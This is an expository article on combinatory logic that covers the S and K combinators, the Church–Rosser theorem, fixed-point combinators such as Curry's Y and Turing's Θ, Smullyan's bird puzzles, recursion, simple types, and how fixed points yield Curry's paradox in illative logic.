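# Fixed-point theorems in combinatory logic and self-referential reasoning by formal agents

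## Combinators, application and equality

Combinatory logic is a formal system in which every expression stands for a function, and any function can take any function, including itself, as its argument. It has two constants, one operation and no bound variables (variables such as the x in "for every x"). It can still express arithmetic and every computable function, which makes it a compact setting for the old question of how a formal system, or an agent whose reasoning follows one, can contain statements about itself, and with what consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic* points out that the pure system is consistent and allows self-application without restriction, even though the liar paradox and Russell's paradox suggest that self-reference might lead to contradiction.

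Moses Schönfinkel presented the idea to the Göttingen Mathematics Society on 7 December 1920, in a talk that Wolfram (2020), in *Where Did Combinators Come From?*, regards as the first complete formalism for universal computation. Henry Sheffer had shown that a single connective, "not both", suffices for propositional logic, and Schönfinkel wanted a single operator for the logic of "all" and "some", where bound variables were the obstacle. A colleague wrote the talk up for publication in 1924. Haskell Curry found the same operators in 1926–27 while analysing the rule of substitution in *Principia Mathematica*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, he then came across Schönfinkel's paper in a library search at Princeton and went to Göttingen to finish his dissertation. The name "combinatory logic" is Curry's, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia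 of Philosophy. In the early 1930s Alonzo Church invented the lambda calculus, which does the same work but keeps bound variables. In its notation, λx.M is the function that takes x to M. Church and Curry both wanted a foundation for all of mathematics, and their early systems turned out to be inconsistent, but the part that deals with functions alone survives.

### Terms and equations

The expressions of the system are *terms*. Variables (x, y, z and so on) and the constants S and K are terms, and if M and N are terms, so is (MN), the *application* of M to N. Parentheses group to the left, so xyz abbreviates ((xy)z), the application of xy to z, which is a different term from x(yz). With this convention, a one-argument function can be written as if it took several arguments, because its value may itself be a function that takes the next argument. A *combinator* is a term built by application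 from S and K alone.

Two equations govern the constants, whatever terms stand in the places of x, y and z:

Kxy = x

Sxyz = xz(yz)

K keeps its first argument and drops its second, so Kx is the constant function with value x. S applies each of its first two arguments to the third, then applies the first result to the second. Equality is also reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and replacing part of a term with an equal part yields an equal term. M = N means that the equations for K and S, together with these rules, suffice to prove it.

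Reading the two equations from left to right turns them into steps of calculation. *Reduction* (→) replaces a part of the form KMN by M, or a part of the form SMNP by MP(NP), any number of times. A term that contains no part of either form is in *normal form*, and no further step is possible. S and K are in normal form, and so is SKK, because S needs three arguments before its equation applies. Given a third, SKK returns it unchanged:

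SKKx → Kx(Kx) → x

SKK therefore acts as the identity function, and I abbreviates it from here on. With I in hand, a term that doubles its argument is easy to find:

SIIx → Ix(Ix) → xx

The step from x to xx, self-application, is the source of all the fixed points to come. It also produces calculations without end, since SII applied to SII reduces to SII(SII) again. A third combinator, S(KS)K, composes functions:

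S(KS)Kxyz → KSx(Kx)yz → S(Kx)yz → Kxz(yz) → x(yz)

Its usual name is B. The term Bxy is the function that applies y to its argument and then x to the result.

### Abstraction

Nobody would guess S(KS)K at sight. There is a routine, however, that produces a term for any function one can describe by a combination of variables and constants, and Barendregt (2013), in the slides *Combinators*, gives the proof in a few lines. The claim is that for every term M and variable x there is a term [x]M which does not contain x and for which ([x]M)x = M. Three clauses construct it:

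1. [x]x is I.
2. [x]M is KM, if x does not occur in M.
3. [x](UV) is S([x]U)([x]V), if x occurs in UV.

The proof goes by induction on the way M is built up. If M is x itself, then Ix = x. If x does not occur in M, then KMx = M. In the remaining case M is an application UV that contains x. U and V are shorter than M, so we may assume that the claim holds for them, and then

S([x]U)([x]V)x = ([x]U)x(([x]V)x) = UV.

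No clause leaves an x in [x]M. Because the equations for S and K hold for all terms, the same calculation works with any term N in place of x, so ([x]M)N equals the result of substituting N for x everywhere in M.

As an example, take the function that accepts x and then y and returns yx. The algorithm works from the inside outwards and removes y first:

[y](yx) is S([y]y)([y]x), which is SI(Kx).

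[x](SI(Kx)) is S([x](SI))([x](Kx)), which is S(K(SI))(S(KK)I).

Applied to a and b, the last term reduces to SI(Ka)b, then to Ib(Kab), and finally to ba. The term can be shortened. *Lambda Calculus and Combinators, an Introduction* (Hindley and Seldin, 2008) adds a clause that turns [x](Ux) into U when x does not occur in U. This would shorten S(KK)I to K here, and it makes terms much shorter when there are many variables. The three clauses are enough to show that [x]M exists. Repeating the abstraction for several variables gives *combinatorial completeness*, meaning that for any term M whose variables are among x₁, …, xₙ there is a combinator X with Xx₁…xₙ = M.

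The notation [x]M is easy to misread, and Hindley and Seldin warn about this twice. It is shorthand for a particular term made of S, K and pieces of M; the bracket [x] is not a symbol of the system, as λx is in the lambda calculus. Two equal terms can therefore have unequal abstractions. For example, Ix equals x, but [x](Ix) is S(KI)I while [x]x is I, and the equations do not make those two terms equal. One may replace equals by equals in a finished term, but not in M before running the algorithm on it.

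### Truth values and numerals

The system has no built-in notion of true and false, but it has terms that do their job. Let t be K and f be KI. Then

tMN = KMN = M

fMN = KIMN = IN = N

so t selects the first of two arguments and f the second. If B equals one of the two, the term BMN behaves as "if B, then M, else N". Negation is the combinator [b](bft): applied to t it gives tft, which is f, and applied to f it gives fft, which is t. Nothing confines B to truth values, though. SMN is a perfectly good term, and S is neither t nor f. A term that looks like a yes-or-no question may thus have no truth value at all, a possibility that will matter once terms refer to themselves.

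Numbers need terms too, and several choices work. Church's numerals represent n by the operation of applying a function n times. A system of Barendregt's from 1976, which Barendregt and Barendsen (2000), in *Introduction to Lambda Calculus*, use, is easier to take apart. It begins with ordered pairs. Let ⟨M, N⟩ be the term [z](zMN), where z is a variable that occurs in neither M nor N. Applied to t the pair gives M, and applied to f it gives N. Corner quotes around a number stand for its numeral:

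⌜0⌝ is I, and ⌜n+1⌝ is ⟨f, ⌜n⌝⟩.

The successor function is [x]⟨f, x⟩. The predecessor is [x](xf), because applying ⟨f, ⌜n⌝⟩ to f returns ⌜n⌝. To test for zero, apply the numeral to t. The result is t for zero (It = t) and f for a successor (⟨f, ⌜n⌝⟩t = f). The usual definition of addition on these numerals refers to addition itself ("if m is 0, the sum is n; otherwise it is the successor of (m−1)+n"), and turning such a definition into a term takes a fixed point.

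### The Church–Rosser theorem

If the equations proved t = f, all of this would be worthless, because any two terms M and N would be equal, since M = tMN = fMN = N. An exercise in Barendregt and Barendsen states that adding an equation to the lambda calculus makes every equation provable exactly when it makes t = f provable, and the same argument works for combinators. In a system whose axioms contain no negation sign, inconsistency means that every equation is provable.

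To show that two terms are *not* equal, one has to rule out every possible proof that they are, including roundabout ones that first expand a term and then reduce it in some other way. The tool for this is a theorem that Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved for the lambda calculus in 1936. In combinatory logic, their theorem is that if M reduces to both N and P, then N and P both reduce to some common term Q.

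Two different one-step reductions of the same term need not reach a common term after one more step each. For example, SKK(KKS) has two reducible parts, the whole term and its argument KKS. Reducing the argument gives SKKK, whose only possible next step gives KK(KK). Reducing the whole term first gives K(KKS)(K(KKS)), which contains two copies of KKS, so reaching KK(KK) takes two more steps, one for each copy. Modern proofs of the Church–Rosser theorem therefore use a larger step that simultaneously reduces any set of non-overlapping parts. Induction on the term shows that any two of these larger steps from the same term can reach a common term after one more larger step each. The theorem follows because ordinary reduction is a chain of these larger steps.

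It extends from reduction to equality. When N = P is provable, a finite chain of reductions and reversed reductions links N to P, and applying the theorem wherever the chain turns yields a term to which both reduce. Now suppose that N and P are both in normal form. Each reduces only to itself, so the common term must be N and must also be P. *Two different normal forms are never equal.*

The terms t and f are K and K(SKK), two different normal forms, so t ≠ f and the system is consistent. Different numerals are also unequal. If ⌜m⌝ = ⌜n⌝ held for some m < n, applying the predecessor m times to both sides would give ⌜0⌝ = ⌜n−m⌝, and applying the test for zero would then give t = f.

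The theorem guarantees that a term has at most one normal form, but not that every reduction ends. SII(SII) has no normal form, and even a term that has one may also have an infinite reduction. For example, f(SII(SII)) reduces immediately to I because f drops its first argument, but one can also reduce that argument forever.

### A term as written and the function it computes

SKK acts as the identity. So does SK(KK), since SK(KK)x → Kx(KKx) → x. They are distinct normal forms, so by the Church–Rosser theorem they are not equal, although they return the same value for every argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to programs that have the same behaviour but different running times. Adding the rule that M = N follows from Mx = Nx, when x occurs in neither M nor N, would make all terms that compute the same function equal. The system used here does not include this rule.

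Terms can be equal, however, without being written the same way. SKKS and S are equal, though the first has four symbols and the second has one. If M = N, then AM = AN for every A, so no combinator can give unequal results for equal terms that are written differently. Hindley and Seldin ask the reader to show, as an exercise, that no A gives S for every single symbol and K for every compound term. S is a single symbol, KSK is compound, and KSK = S, so such an A would yield S = K.

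Barendregt (2009), in *Lambda Calculus & Combinatory Logic*, gives a stronger example. No term P can recover the function from an application, so that P(xy) = x for all x and y. The terms tII and fII both equal I. If P existed, applying it twice to tII would give t and applying it twice to fII would give f, so t would equal f and equality would again collapse.

Programmers face the same limit with compiled code. Geuvers (2015) contrasts the text of a program, which one can inspect and edit, with the compiled executable, a black box that one can only run on inputs. Similarly, a combinator can use another combinator given as its argument but cannot inspect how that argument is written. To work on the text, it must receive the text as data, which can take the form of numerals. We assign a number to the written form of every term and write ⌜M⌝, the *code* of M, for the numeral of M's number.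 Although tII = fII, the codes ⌜tII⌝ and ⌜fII⌝ are different numerals, and a combinator can tell different numerals apart. Using codes of a related kind, Barendregt finds terms that do what P cannot, extracting the codes of M and N from the code of MN.

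## Every function has a fixed point

The last section postponed defining addition because the usual definition refers to addition itself. Such a definition is an equation with the unknown on both sides, and a single theorem gives solutions to all equations of this kind. A *fixed point* of a term F is a term X with FX = X. In ordinary arithmetic, doubling has the fixed point 0, but adding one has no fixed point. The *first fixed point theorem* states that in combinatory logic every term F has a fixed point.

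### The proof

Take a variable x that does not occur in F, and let

W = [x]F(xx)

X = WW

Then

X = WW = ([x]F(xx))W = F(WW) = FX.

The first equality is the definition of X. The second comes from expanding only the left-hand W. The third follows from the basic property of abstraction, by substituting W for x in F(xx), and the last uses the definition of X again. Barendregt's slides *Combinators* present this proof as the second insight of the subject, after abstraction.

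W contains one F, so WW contains two and F(WW) contains three. In WW, the left-hand W is the function and the right-hand W is its argument. The function duplicates its argument and puts F in front. The step from WW to F(WW) therefore uses up the left-hand W, leaving its F in front, and copies the right-hand W, which supplies the two Fs inside the parentheses. The two copies form WW again, so the step can repeat, giving X = FX = F(FX) = F(F(FX)), and so on.

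The three clauses for abstraction turn W into S(KF)(SII), and with this term the calculation runs forwards by reduction alone:

WW → KFW(SIIW) → F(SIIW) → F(WW)

### One combinator for every F

The proof builds a different X for each F, but always in the same way, so a single combinator can do the building. SII doubles its argument, and B, which is short for S(KS)K, composes two functions. BF(SII) is therefore the function that doubles its argument and then applies F, which is the job of W. Doubling that function gives SII(BF(SII)). If we now put a variable f for F and abstract it, using Hindley and Seldin's shortcut to turn [f](Bf) into B, we get

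Y = S(K(SII))(S(S(KS)K)(K(SII))).

To check it, apply Y to F:

YF = K(SII)F(SB(K(SII))F)

= SII(SB(K(SII))F)

= SII(BF(K(SII)F))

= SII(BF(SII))

Since BF = S(KS)KF → KSF(KF) → S(KF), the term BF(SII) reduces to S(KF)(SII), which is W. So YF = SIIW = WW = F(WW) = F(YF).

A term Y with YF = F(YF) for every F is a *fixed-point combinator*. This one is the combinatory form of a lambda term named after Curry, λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)).

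YF and F(YF) are equal because both reduce to F(WW), as the Open Logic Project's *Fixed-Point Combinators* points out for the lambda version. But when F is a variable, YF never reduces to F(YF) itself, because the first step breaks up Y and no later step restores it. This can be a problem because a computer running a program can only reduce terms. Barendregt and Manzonetto (2011), in *Turing's contributions to lambda calculus*, note that many applications need a fixed point that reduces to F applied to that fixed point.

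Alan Turing supplied a combinator with that property in 1937. Let A be S(K(SI))(SII), for which Axy → y(xxy), and let Θ be AA. Then

ΘF = AAF → F(AAF) = F(ΘF),

with every step a reduction. The trick is that A receives F as a second argument and passes it along, so that the whole of ΘF reappears.

The term A has the same form as W, with SI in the place of F, so Θ is exactly the fixed point of SI that the proof above constructs. Any other fixed point of SI would also do. If Z = SIZ, then

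ZF = SIZF = IF(ZF) = F(ZF),

and Z is a fixed-point combinator. Barendregt and Manzonetto credit this lemma to Böhm and van der Mey. In the lambda calculus the converse holds as well, and every fixed-point combinator is a fixed point of SI. With the weaker equality used here it fails, because Y and SIY are two different normal forms.

The lemma also produces new fixed-point combinators from old ones, since Y(SI) is a fixed point of SI whenever Y is a fixed-point combinator. Starting from Curry's Y, the first new one is Turing's Θ. Repeatedly applying the result to SI gives an infinite sequence. Endrullis, Hendriks and Klop proved in 2010 that, in the lambda calculus, the sequence starting from Curry's Y never repeats. *Discriminating Lambda-Terms Using Clocked Boehm Trees* (2012) lists the question as open for an arbitrary starting fixed-point combinator.

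### Smullyan's forest

The logician Raymond Smullyan retold this as a story about birds in *To Mock a Mockingbird* (1985). If you call the name of a bird y to a bird x, x answers with the name of some bird, written xy. A bird x is *fond* of y if xy = y, which means that y is a fixed point of x. A *mockingbird* M answers each bird's name with whatever that bird would answer to its own name, so Mx = xx. For the rest of this section, M is SII. A *sage bird* is a fixed-point combinator, because it answers the name of any bird x with the name of a bird of which x is fond.

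The forest version of the theorem assumes a mockingbird and the composition of any two birds. Let a be any bird. Some bird c composes a with M, so that cx = a(Mx) for every x. Call c's own name to it, and

cc = a(Mc) = a(cc).

So a is fond of cc. The proof needs both assumptions. The discussion below Lippert's *The names of birds, part 1* describes a forest of two birds, a and M, in which aM = a and aa = Ma = MM = M. M is a mockingbird there, but a is fond of neither bird. A bird that composed a with M would have to answer every call with a, and neither bird does.

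The same discussion connects the theorem with Cantor's diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each bird and a column for each name, where each entry is the bird's answer to that name. The mockingbird's row repeats the diagonal of the table, and c's row is the diagonal with a applied to every entry. If a changed every name it heard, c's row would differ from every row in the table, including itself, which is impossible. The entry where c's row crosses the diagonal is both cc and a(cc), so a must leave that entry unchanged.

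A *lark* L combines the composition and the doubling: Lxy = x(yy). Putting Lx for y gives

Lx(Lx) = x(Lx(Lx)),

so every bird x is fond of Lx(Lx), and a forest with a lark needs neither a mockingbird nor composition. In terms of S and K, SB(K(SII)) is a lark, and Curry's combinator contains it. Y is S(KM)L, which hands F to the lark and the answer to the mockingbird. Smullyan's *owl*, with Oxy = y(xy), is SI. Böhm and van der Mey's lemma then becomes the observation that owls are fond only of sages.

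### Recursion

Now for addition. With σ for the successor function [x]⟨f, x⟩, mt for the zero test and mf for the predecessor of m, we want a term "plus" such that

plus m n = mtn(σ(plus(mf)n)).

This is the definition from the last section, with mt selecting one of its two cases. The right-hand side mentions plus, so we replace it with a variable a and abstract:

G = [a][m][n](mtn(σ(a(mf)n)))

G is an ordinary combinator whose definition is not circular. It takes any function a and returns a function that uses a to complete the addition. For any a, Ga adds correctly when m is 0, G(Ga) adds correctly when m is 0 or 1, and each further G extends the range by one. Applying G to a fixed point of G leaves it unchanged, so the fixed point must already add correctly for every m. We therefore let plus be YG, which gives the equation we wanted, plus = G plus.

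To add 2 and 1:

plus⌜2⌝⌜1⌝ = ⌜2⌝t⌜1⌝(σ(plus(⌜2⌝f)⌜1⌝))

= f⌜1⌝(σ(plus⌜1⌝⌜1⌝))

= σ(plus⌜1⌝⌜1⌝)

= σ(σ(plus⌜0⌝⌜1⌝))

= σ(σ(t⌜1⌝(…)))

= σ(σ⌜1⌝) = ⌜3⌝

In the fifth line, the dots stand for another call to plus, which t discards. A reduction that evaluated the discarded part first might never reach the answer.

Multiplication is repeated addition and has the same kind of definition. For the factorial, the lecture notes *Computability theory* call the function corresponding to G "metafact". Metafact takes a function a and returns the function whose value is 1 at 0 and n · a(n−1) at any other n. Its fixed point, applied to 3, unfolds to 3 · (2 · (1 · 1)), or 6.

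In these examples the argument shrinks at every call. It need not, and Turing invented Θ for a case where it grows. Turing (1937), in *The þ-function in λ-K-conversion*, wanted a term that finds the least number, from n upwards, with a given property q. If qn is t when n has the property and f when it does not, the search has to satisfy

search q n = qnn(search q (σn)).

That is, the function returns n if n has the property, and otherwise searches from n+1. Θ solves this equation just as it solves the one for addition. But if no number from n on has the property, the calculation goes on forever.

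### Strange solutions

The theorem also applies to functions that seem to have no fixed point, such as the successor function σ. It gives a term X with X = σX = ⟨f, X⟩, so X is its own successor. X tests as nonzero, since Xt = f, and its predecessor is X, since Xf = X. This causes no contradiction, because X is not a numeral. If X were ⌜n⌝, then ⌜n⌝ would equal ⌜n+1⌝, but different numerals are unequal. Negation is also a combinator, so it has a fixed point too, and the next section begins with it.

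For F = K, the construction gives W = S(KK)(SII) and X = WW, with X = KX. Applied to any term y at all,

Xy = KXy = X.

X returns itself when applied to any number of arguments, whatever they are. In the forest, such a bird is called *hopelessly egocentric*. X has no normal form. If it had a normal form N, then N = KN. K reduces only when it has two arguments, so KN would also be a normal form, and two equal normal forms must be the same term. But KN is one symbol longer than N. The same argument, with a variable x in place of K, shows that no fixed point of a variable has a normal form.

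A term can have many fixed points or only one. Every term is a fixed point of I, but I is the only fixed point of KI, because KIX = I for every X. In the lambda calculus, nobody knows whether a closed term (one without free variables) can have, for example, exactly two closed fixed points. Manzonetto, Polonsky and colleagues prove in *The fixed point property and a technique to harness double fixed point* that the number is always one or infinity if the fixed points may contain free variables.

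### How little suffices

S and K can express every computable function, but fixed points require far less. Logicians distinguish two properties of a system of combinators when they study how much less is enough. A system has the *weak fixed point property* if every term x has a fixed point, and the *strong fixed point property* if a single combinator Y satisfies Yx = x(Yx) for every x.

For every term to have a fixed point, some combinator must duplicate an argument. A system with only B, K, I and C, where C swaps two arguments (Cxyz = xzy), has no such combinator. Each reduction step removes at least one symbol, so every reduction ends and every term has a normal form. By the length argument, a variable then has no fixed point, so the system lacks even the weak property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions {B, C, K} and {B, C, I} as systems in which no fixed-point combinator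 is definable.

B and M together have the weak property, because M(BxM) is a fixed point of x:

M(BxM) → BxM(BxM) → x(M(BxM))

To get the strong property from this, we have to move x out of the middle of BxM. C does this, since CBMx → BxM, and so BM(CBM) is a fixed-point combinator. We can also use Smullyan's *warbler*, which takes x and y to xyy. It is usually written W, but W already has a meaning here, so we call it D. Then DI is a mockingbird, BDB is a lark, and BM(BDB) is a fixed-point combinator. B and D are enough even without I. *A case study in automated theorem proving* reports one previously known fixed-point combinator made from B and D, and four more found with the help of two theorem-proving programs.

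Smullyan asked whether a sage could be made from B and M alone. *Problem # 4* (Statman, 2006) cites proofs from the early 1990s that no combination Y of B and M *reduces* as Turing's does, from Yx to x(Yx). This left open whether Yx and x(Yx) could still be equal, as they are for Curry's combinator. A 2011 manuscript by Statman offered a proof that they cannot be, but it contained an error, and *Some Tweets About Mockingbirds* (Statman, 2017) described the answer as still unknown.

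*Bluebirds and mockingbirds cannot produce a fixed-point combinator* (Imamura, 2026), a preprint from last month, proves that no Y made from B, M and I satisfies Yx = x(Yx). This is hard to prove because some terms come very close. For example, if T is BM(B(BM)B), then Tx reduces to terms with any number of x's in front, but the rest of the term is never equal to Tx.

Imamura tells such cases apart by reducing terms in a fixed order, leftmost and innermost first. If a term has no normal form, its reduction must use M infinitely often, since the steps for B and I only shorten terms. At each use of M, Imamura records how many x's stand before the part being reduced and how many are in the argument that M copies. This gives an infinite sequence of pairs. Two sequences count as the same if removing some finite beginning from each makes them identical, and equal terms always have the same sequence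 in this sense. Putting an extra x in front of a term raises the first number in every pair by one. The main theorem shows that for a term Yx this always gives a different sequence, so Yx and x(Yx) cannot be equal.

A companion paper, *Finite BM-algebras and fixed-point combinators* (Imamura, 2026), explains why searching for a small counterexample had failed. It proves that every finite multiplication table with elements that behave like B and M also has an element that behaves like Y. Before proving this, Imamura checked every table with up to 12 elements by computer and found no counterexample. Infinite counterexamples do exist. Whether B, D and I can make a combinator that reduces as Turing's does is still open.

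### Simple types

Requiring every function to have a specified argument type rules out most of these terms. A *simple type* is either a basic type or A → B, the type of functions from A to B. A term of type A → B applies only to terms of type A, and the result has type B. In xx, the first x is a function, so its type must be A → B for some A and B. The second x is its argument, so it must have type A. Both are the same x, so A and A → B would have to be the same type, which is impossible because A → B is longer than A. SII has no type for this reason, and neither does Curry's Y.

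Simple types also rule out fixed-point combinators that avoid typing xx, because every simply typed lambda term has a normal form. Turing proved this in a note that Robin Gandy published only in 1980, after Turing's death. Barendregt and Manzonetto reconstruct the argument as follows. Every reducible part of a term consists of a function and its argument, and its length is defined as the length of the function's type. Let k be the greatest length in the term and n the number of reducible parts that have it. Reducing the rightmost of these parts can copy other reducible parts, but only parts further to the right, which are shorter, and any new ones it creates are shorter too. Each step therefore lowers either n or k. When k falls, n may rise, but this can happen only finitely often, so the process ends in a normal form. William Tait later proved that reduction ends whatever order the parts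 are reduced in.

If a fixed-point combinator Y had a simple type, it would be a function type. Then for a variable x of the right type, the term Yx would have a normal form. But Yx is a fixed point of x, and by the length argument, no fixed point of a variable has a normal form. So no fixed-point combinator has a simple type.

One can add Y as a new constant with type (A → A) → A for every A. Programming languages that allow unrestricted recursion do something similar, but they lose the guarantee that programs stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one reads the arrow as "implies", the types of combinators are exactly the theorems about implication in intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle. I has type A → A, so with the new constant YI would have type A for any A, and every formula would become a theorem.

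### Values and texts

The theorem gives a term X equal to the value of F at X. This value doesn't depend on how X is written, because a combinator gives equal results for equal terms. So if X is a fixed point of F, every term equal to X is too, whatever its length. The theorem doesn't help us find a term equal to the numeral for its own number of symbols, since no F maps every term to its length.

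The recursive addition function calls itself on smaller numbers but cannot count its own symbols or check whether it contains K. Kavvos (2017) calls a program's access to its own code *intensional recursion* in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*. For X to have this access, F must receive the code ⌜X⌝, so the equation to solve is F⌜X⌝ = X.

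## Why fixed points make a naive logic inconsistent

Let N be the negation combinator, [x](xft). Like every other term it has a fixed point, so

YN = N(YN).

This is the liar sentence in the form of a term, something equal to its own negation. If YN were t, then t would equal Nt, which is f. If it were f, then f would equal Nf, which is t. Since t ≠ f, YN is neither. Calculating its value doesn't help, because YN reduces to WW, where W now stands for [x]N(xx), and

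WW → N(WW) → WWft → N(WW)ft → WWftft → …

Each round adds another f and t on the right, and no truth value ever appears on the left to select one of them. By a standard theorem, if a term has a normal form, always reducing the leftmost reducible part reaches it. Here that process never ends, so YN has no normal form.

Some other fixed points of N do have one. Since t is K,

N(Kt) = Ktft = tt = Kt,

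and Kt, which is in normal form, equals its own negation. It is not a truth value either, and no fixed point of N can be.

Pure combinatory logic therefore survives the liar. To get a contradiction from YN = N(YN), we would have to add that every term equals t or f, and the equations for S and K imply nothing of the kind. There isn't even a combinator that tells truth values from other terms. Suppose that VX were t for every truth value X and f for every other term. Let X be a fixed point of [x](Vx(Nx)t), so that

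X = VX(NX)t.

If VX = t, then X is a truth value and equals NX, which is impossible. If VX = f, then X = t. But t is a truth value, so VX should have been t. Therefore no such V exists.

### Curry's paradox

Curry's name for the theory of combinators with logic added was *illative* combinatory logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the past participle of the Latin *infero*, "to conclude". In such a system one can assert a term, and ⊢ X means that the system proves X. Let P be a new constant for implication, so that PXZ reads "if X, then Z". A naive logic has rules that hold for all terms, and four of them are enough for what follows:

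- *Equality*: from ⊢ X and X = Z, infer ⊢ Z.
- *Identity*: ⊢ PXX.
- *Contraction*: from ⊢ PX(PXZ), infer ⊢ PXZ.
- *Modus ponens*: from ⊢ PXZ and ⊢ X, infer ⊢ Z.

Now take any term Q whatever, and let X be a fixed point of [x](PxQ), so that X = PXQ. Then:

1. ⊢ PXX, by identity.
2. ⊢ PX(PXQ), from 1 by equality, since the second X equals PXQ.
3. ⊢ PXQ, from 2 by contraction.
4. ⊢ X, from 3 by equality, since PXQ equals X.
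5. ⊢ Q, from 3 and 4 by modus ponens.

The system proves every term, so it is inconsistent. X corresponds to an English sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then time is infinite", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017).

Contraction follows from modus ponens and conditional proof, two ordinary habits of reasoning, though it looks like the least familiar rule. Suppose we have proved PX(PXQ), and assume X. Modus ponens gives PXQ, and a second modus ponens, again using X, gives Q. We have derived Q from the assumption X, so we conclude PXQ by *conditional proof*. Contraction allows us to use the assumption X twice and state it once.

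Identity is less important. Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-Type Paradoxes*, sets out a version that starts from X = PX(PXQ) instead. If we state contraction as an axiom, one instance of it is

⊢ P(PX(PXQ))(PXQ).

Replacing PX(PXQ) with X turns this into ⊢ PX(PXQ), which is equal to ⊢ X. Modus ponens then gives PXQ, and applying it again gives Q. Bimbó also uses a truth table to show that "X if and only if (if X, then if X, then Q)" is true only when X and Q are both true. The same holds for the shorter "X if and only if (if X, then Q)". Either equivalence therefore implies Q in classical logic, and the first fixed point theorem supplies such an X for every Q.

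The derivation does not use negation. Russell's paradox has the same form, with negation in place of "implies Q". If we read xz as "z belongs to x", the W we used for negation is the set of everything that does not belong to itself, and WW = N(WW) is Russell's contradiction. Replacing N by [x](PxQ) gives Curry's paradox. Arthur Prior observed in 1955 that Russell's paradox needs only the properties that negation shares with implication. Peter Geach concluded in the same year that a logic with an unusual negation may avoid the liar paradox, but that the unusual negation alone won't protect it from Curry's paradox.

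One can see what pure combinatory logic lacks by defining an implication within it. The combinator [x][y](xyt) gives the right answers on truth values. Let P be this combinator for a moment, and let ⊢ X mean X = t. For Q = f, the equation X = PXQ becomes X = Xft, so X is a fixed point of negation. Kt is one, but

P(Kt)(Kt) = Kt(Kt)t = tt = Kt,

which is not t. Identity holds for truth values and fails for Kt, so the derivation stops at line 1. The trouble starts when a logic asserts PXX for all terms.

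### Sixty pages and three pages

Curry first learned of the problem in 1934, when Rosser wrote to him that he and Stephen Kleene had proved both Church's system and Curry's inconsistent. Their proof, published in *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (Kleene and Rosser, 1935), is a much longer argument that derives Richard's paradox inside the two systems. That paradox starts from a list of all English phrases that define a real number. It then defines a number that differs from the nth number on the list in its nth decimal place, for every n. This definition is itself an English phrase, so the number is on the list and would have to differ from itself.

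To repeat this inside a formal system, Kleene and Rosser had to number its expressions and represent facts about them as facts about numbers. The full proof took sixty pages, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Illative combinatory logic*. Church and his students then gave up on the logic, while Curry looked for the cause of the inconsistency. His analysis, *The paradox of Kleene and Rosser* (1941), is 63 pages long, but he presented his own paradox the next year in only three. The fixed point provides the self-reference directly, so Curry did not have to number expressions.

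Curry said that some of Rudolf Carnap's work suggested the central idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox* calls this puzzling, because Carnap's discussion contains nothing like Curry's proof. It conjectures that Curry was thinking of Carnap's observation that, for any property expressible in a suitable language, some sentence attributes that property to itself. The property need not be "unprovable", so one might try a conditional property instead.

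### Weakening the logic

Line 3 depends on contraction, so an obvious remedy is to drop contraction. Moh Shaw-Kwei proposed this in 1954, and he also showed why a weaker implication may not be weak enough. In Łukasiewicz's logic with the truth values 0, ½ and 1, x → z is 1 if x ≤ z, and 1 − x + z otherwise. The negation of x is 1 − x, so a liar sentence can have the value ½. Curry's equation also has a solution when Q is false, since ½ → 0 = ½. Contraction fails for this value, because ½ → (½ → 0) is 1 while ½ → 0 is ½.

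But Bimbó's equation X = X → (X → Q) has no solution when Q is 0, because the right side is 0 when X is 1, and 1 when X is ½ or 0. The double conditional "if X, then if X, then Z" obeys identity, contraction and modus ponens, although the single conditional does not obey contraction. The five-line derivation therefore works if the double conditional is used throughout.

Contraction relies on reusing assumptions and on conditional proof, so a logic that avoids the paradox has to change one of these. Some logicians count the uses of an assumption, so that a conclusion derived by using X twice follows from "X, X" and not from X. Others reject conditional proof. Counting assumptions also affects how a logic can treat "and". Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that the paradox returns if a logic accepts both "if (X implies Q) and X, then Q" and the interchangeability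 of "X and X" with X. Since X equals "X implies Q", the first principle becomes "if X and X, then Q", and the second shortens this to "if X, then Q".

Mathematicians freely reuse assumptions, so these logics require them to recheck a great many proofs. Curry thought the available logics were either ad hoc or inadequate for mathematics. David Ripley and Jc Beall defend different forms of a more recent proposal, which keeps contraction but rejects modus ponens, so one can accept lines 3 and 4 without accepting Q. This blocks the paradox, but an implication is much less useful if proving it and its antecedent does not prove its consequent.

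The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a difficulty for some of these proposals. Suppose PXZ means "Z follows from X in the theory itself." If Z follows from X, it seems the theory should prove PXZ, so rejecting conditional proof is less attractive. Rejecting modus ponens is awkward for a similar reason.

### Restricting the propositions

Curry kept the term X and restricted the rules. In his view, X is meaningful and denotes something, but not a proposition, and logical rules apply to propositions. He considered it an advantage that his system could form the paradoxical terms, because this made it possible to analyse the paradoxes within the system.

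Illative combinatory logic turns this into a precise condition. One system takes as its basic constant Ξ, where ΞAB means that everything in A is in B. Implication is then a special case, with Ξ(KX)(KZ) as PXZ. A further constant L marks the terms over which one may quantify, so LA means "A is a set". Let HX be L(KX), which means "X is a proposition". For implication, the new rules come to this:

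- If Z follows from the assumption X, and ⊢ HX, then ⊢ PXZ.
- If HZ follows from the assumption X, and ⊢ HX, then ⊢ H(PXZ).

We can still assume Curry's X and derive Q, but to conclude PXQ by the first rule we also need HX. Since X = PXQ, the second rule would give us HX only if we already had it.

Although that route is circular, others may not be. Curry and his school proposed several weaker systems whose consistency remained open, but others later proved that most of his attempts to put conditions of this kind into the axioms were inconsistent. The system above is consistent. Sixty years after Church and Curry began, Barendregt, Bunder and Dekkers (1993), in *Systems of illative combinatory logic complete for first-order propositional and predicate calculus*, showed how to translate ordinary logic into systems like it. For formulas with only "if … then" and "for all", the system proves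 the translation exactly when intuitionistic logic proves the formula. Some formulas have no proof in intuitionistic logic, so the system does not prove everything.

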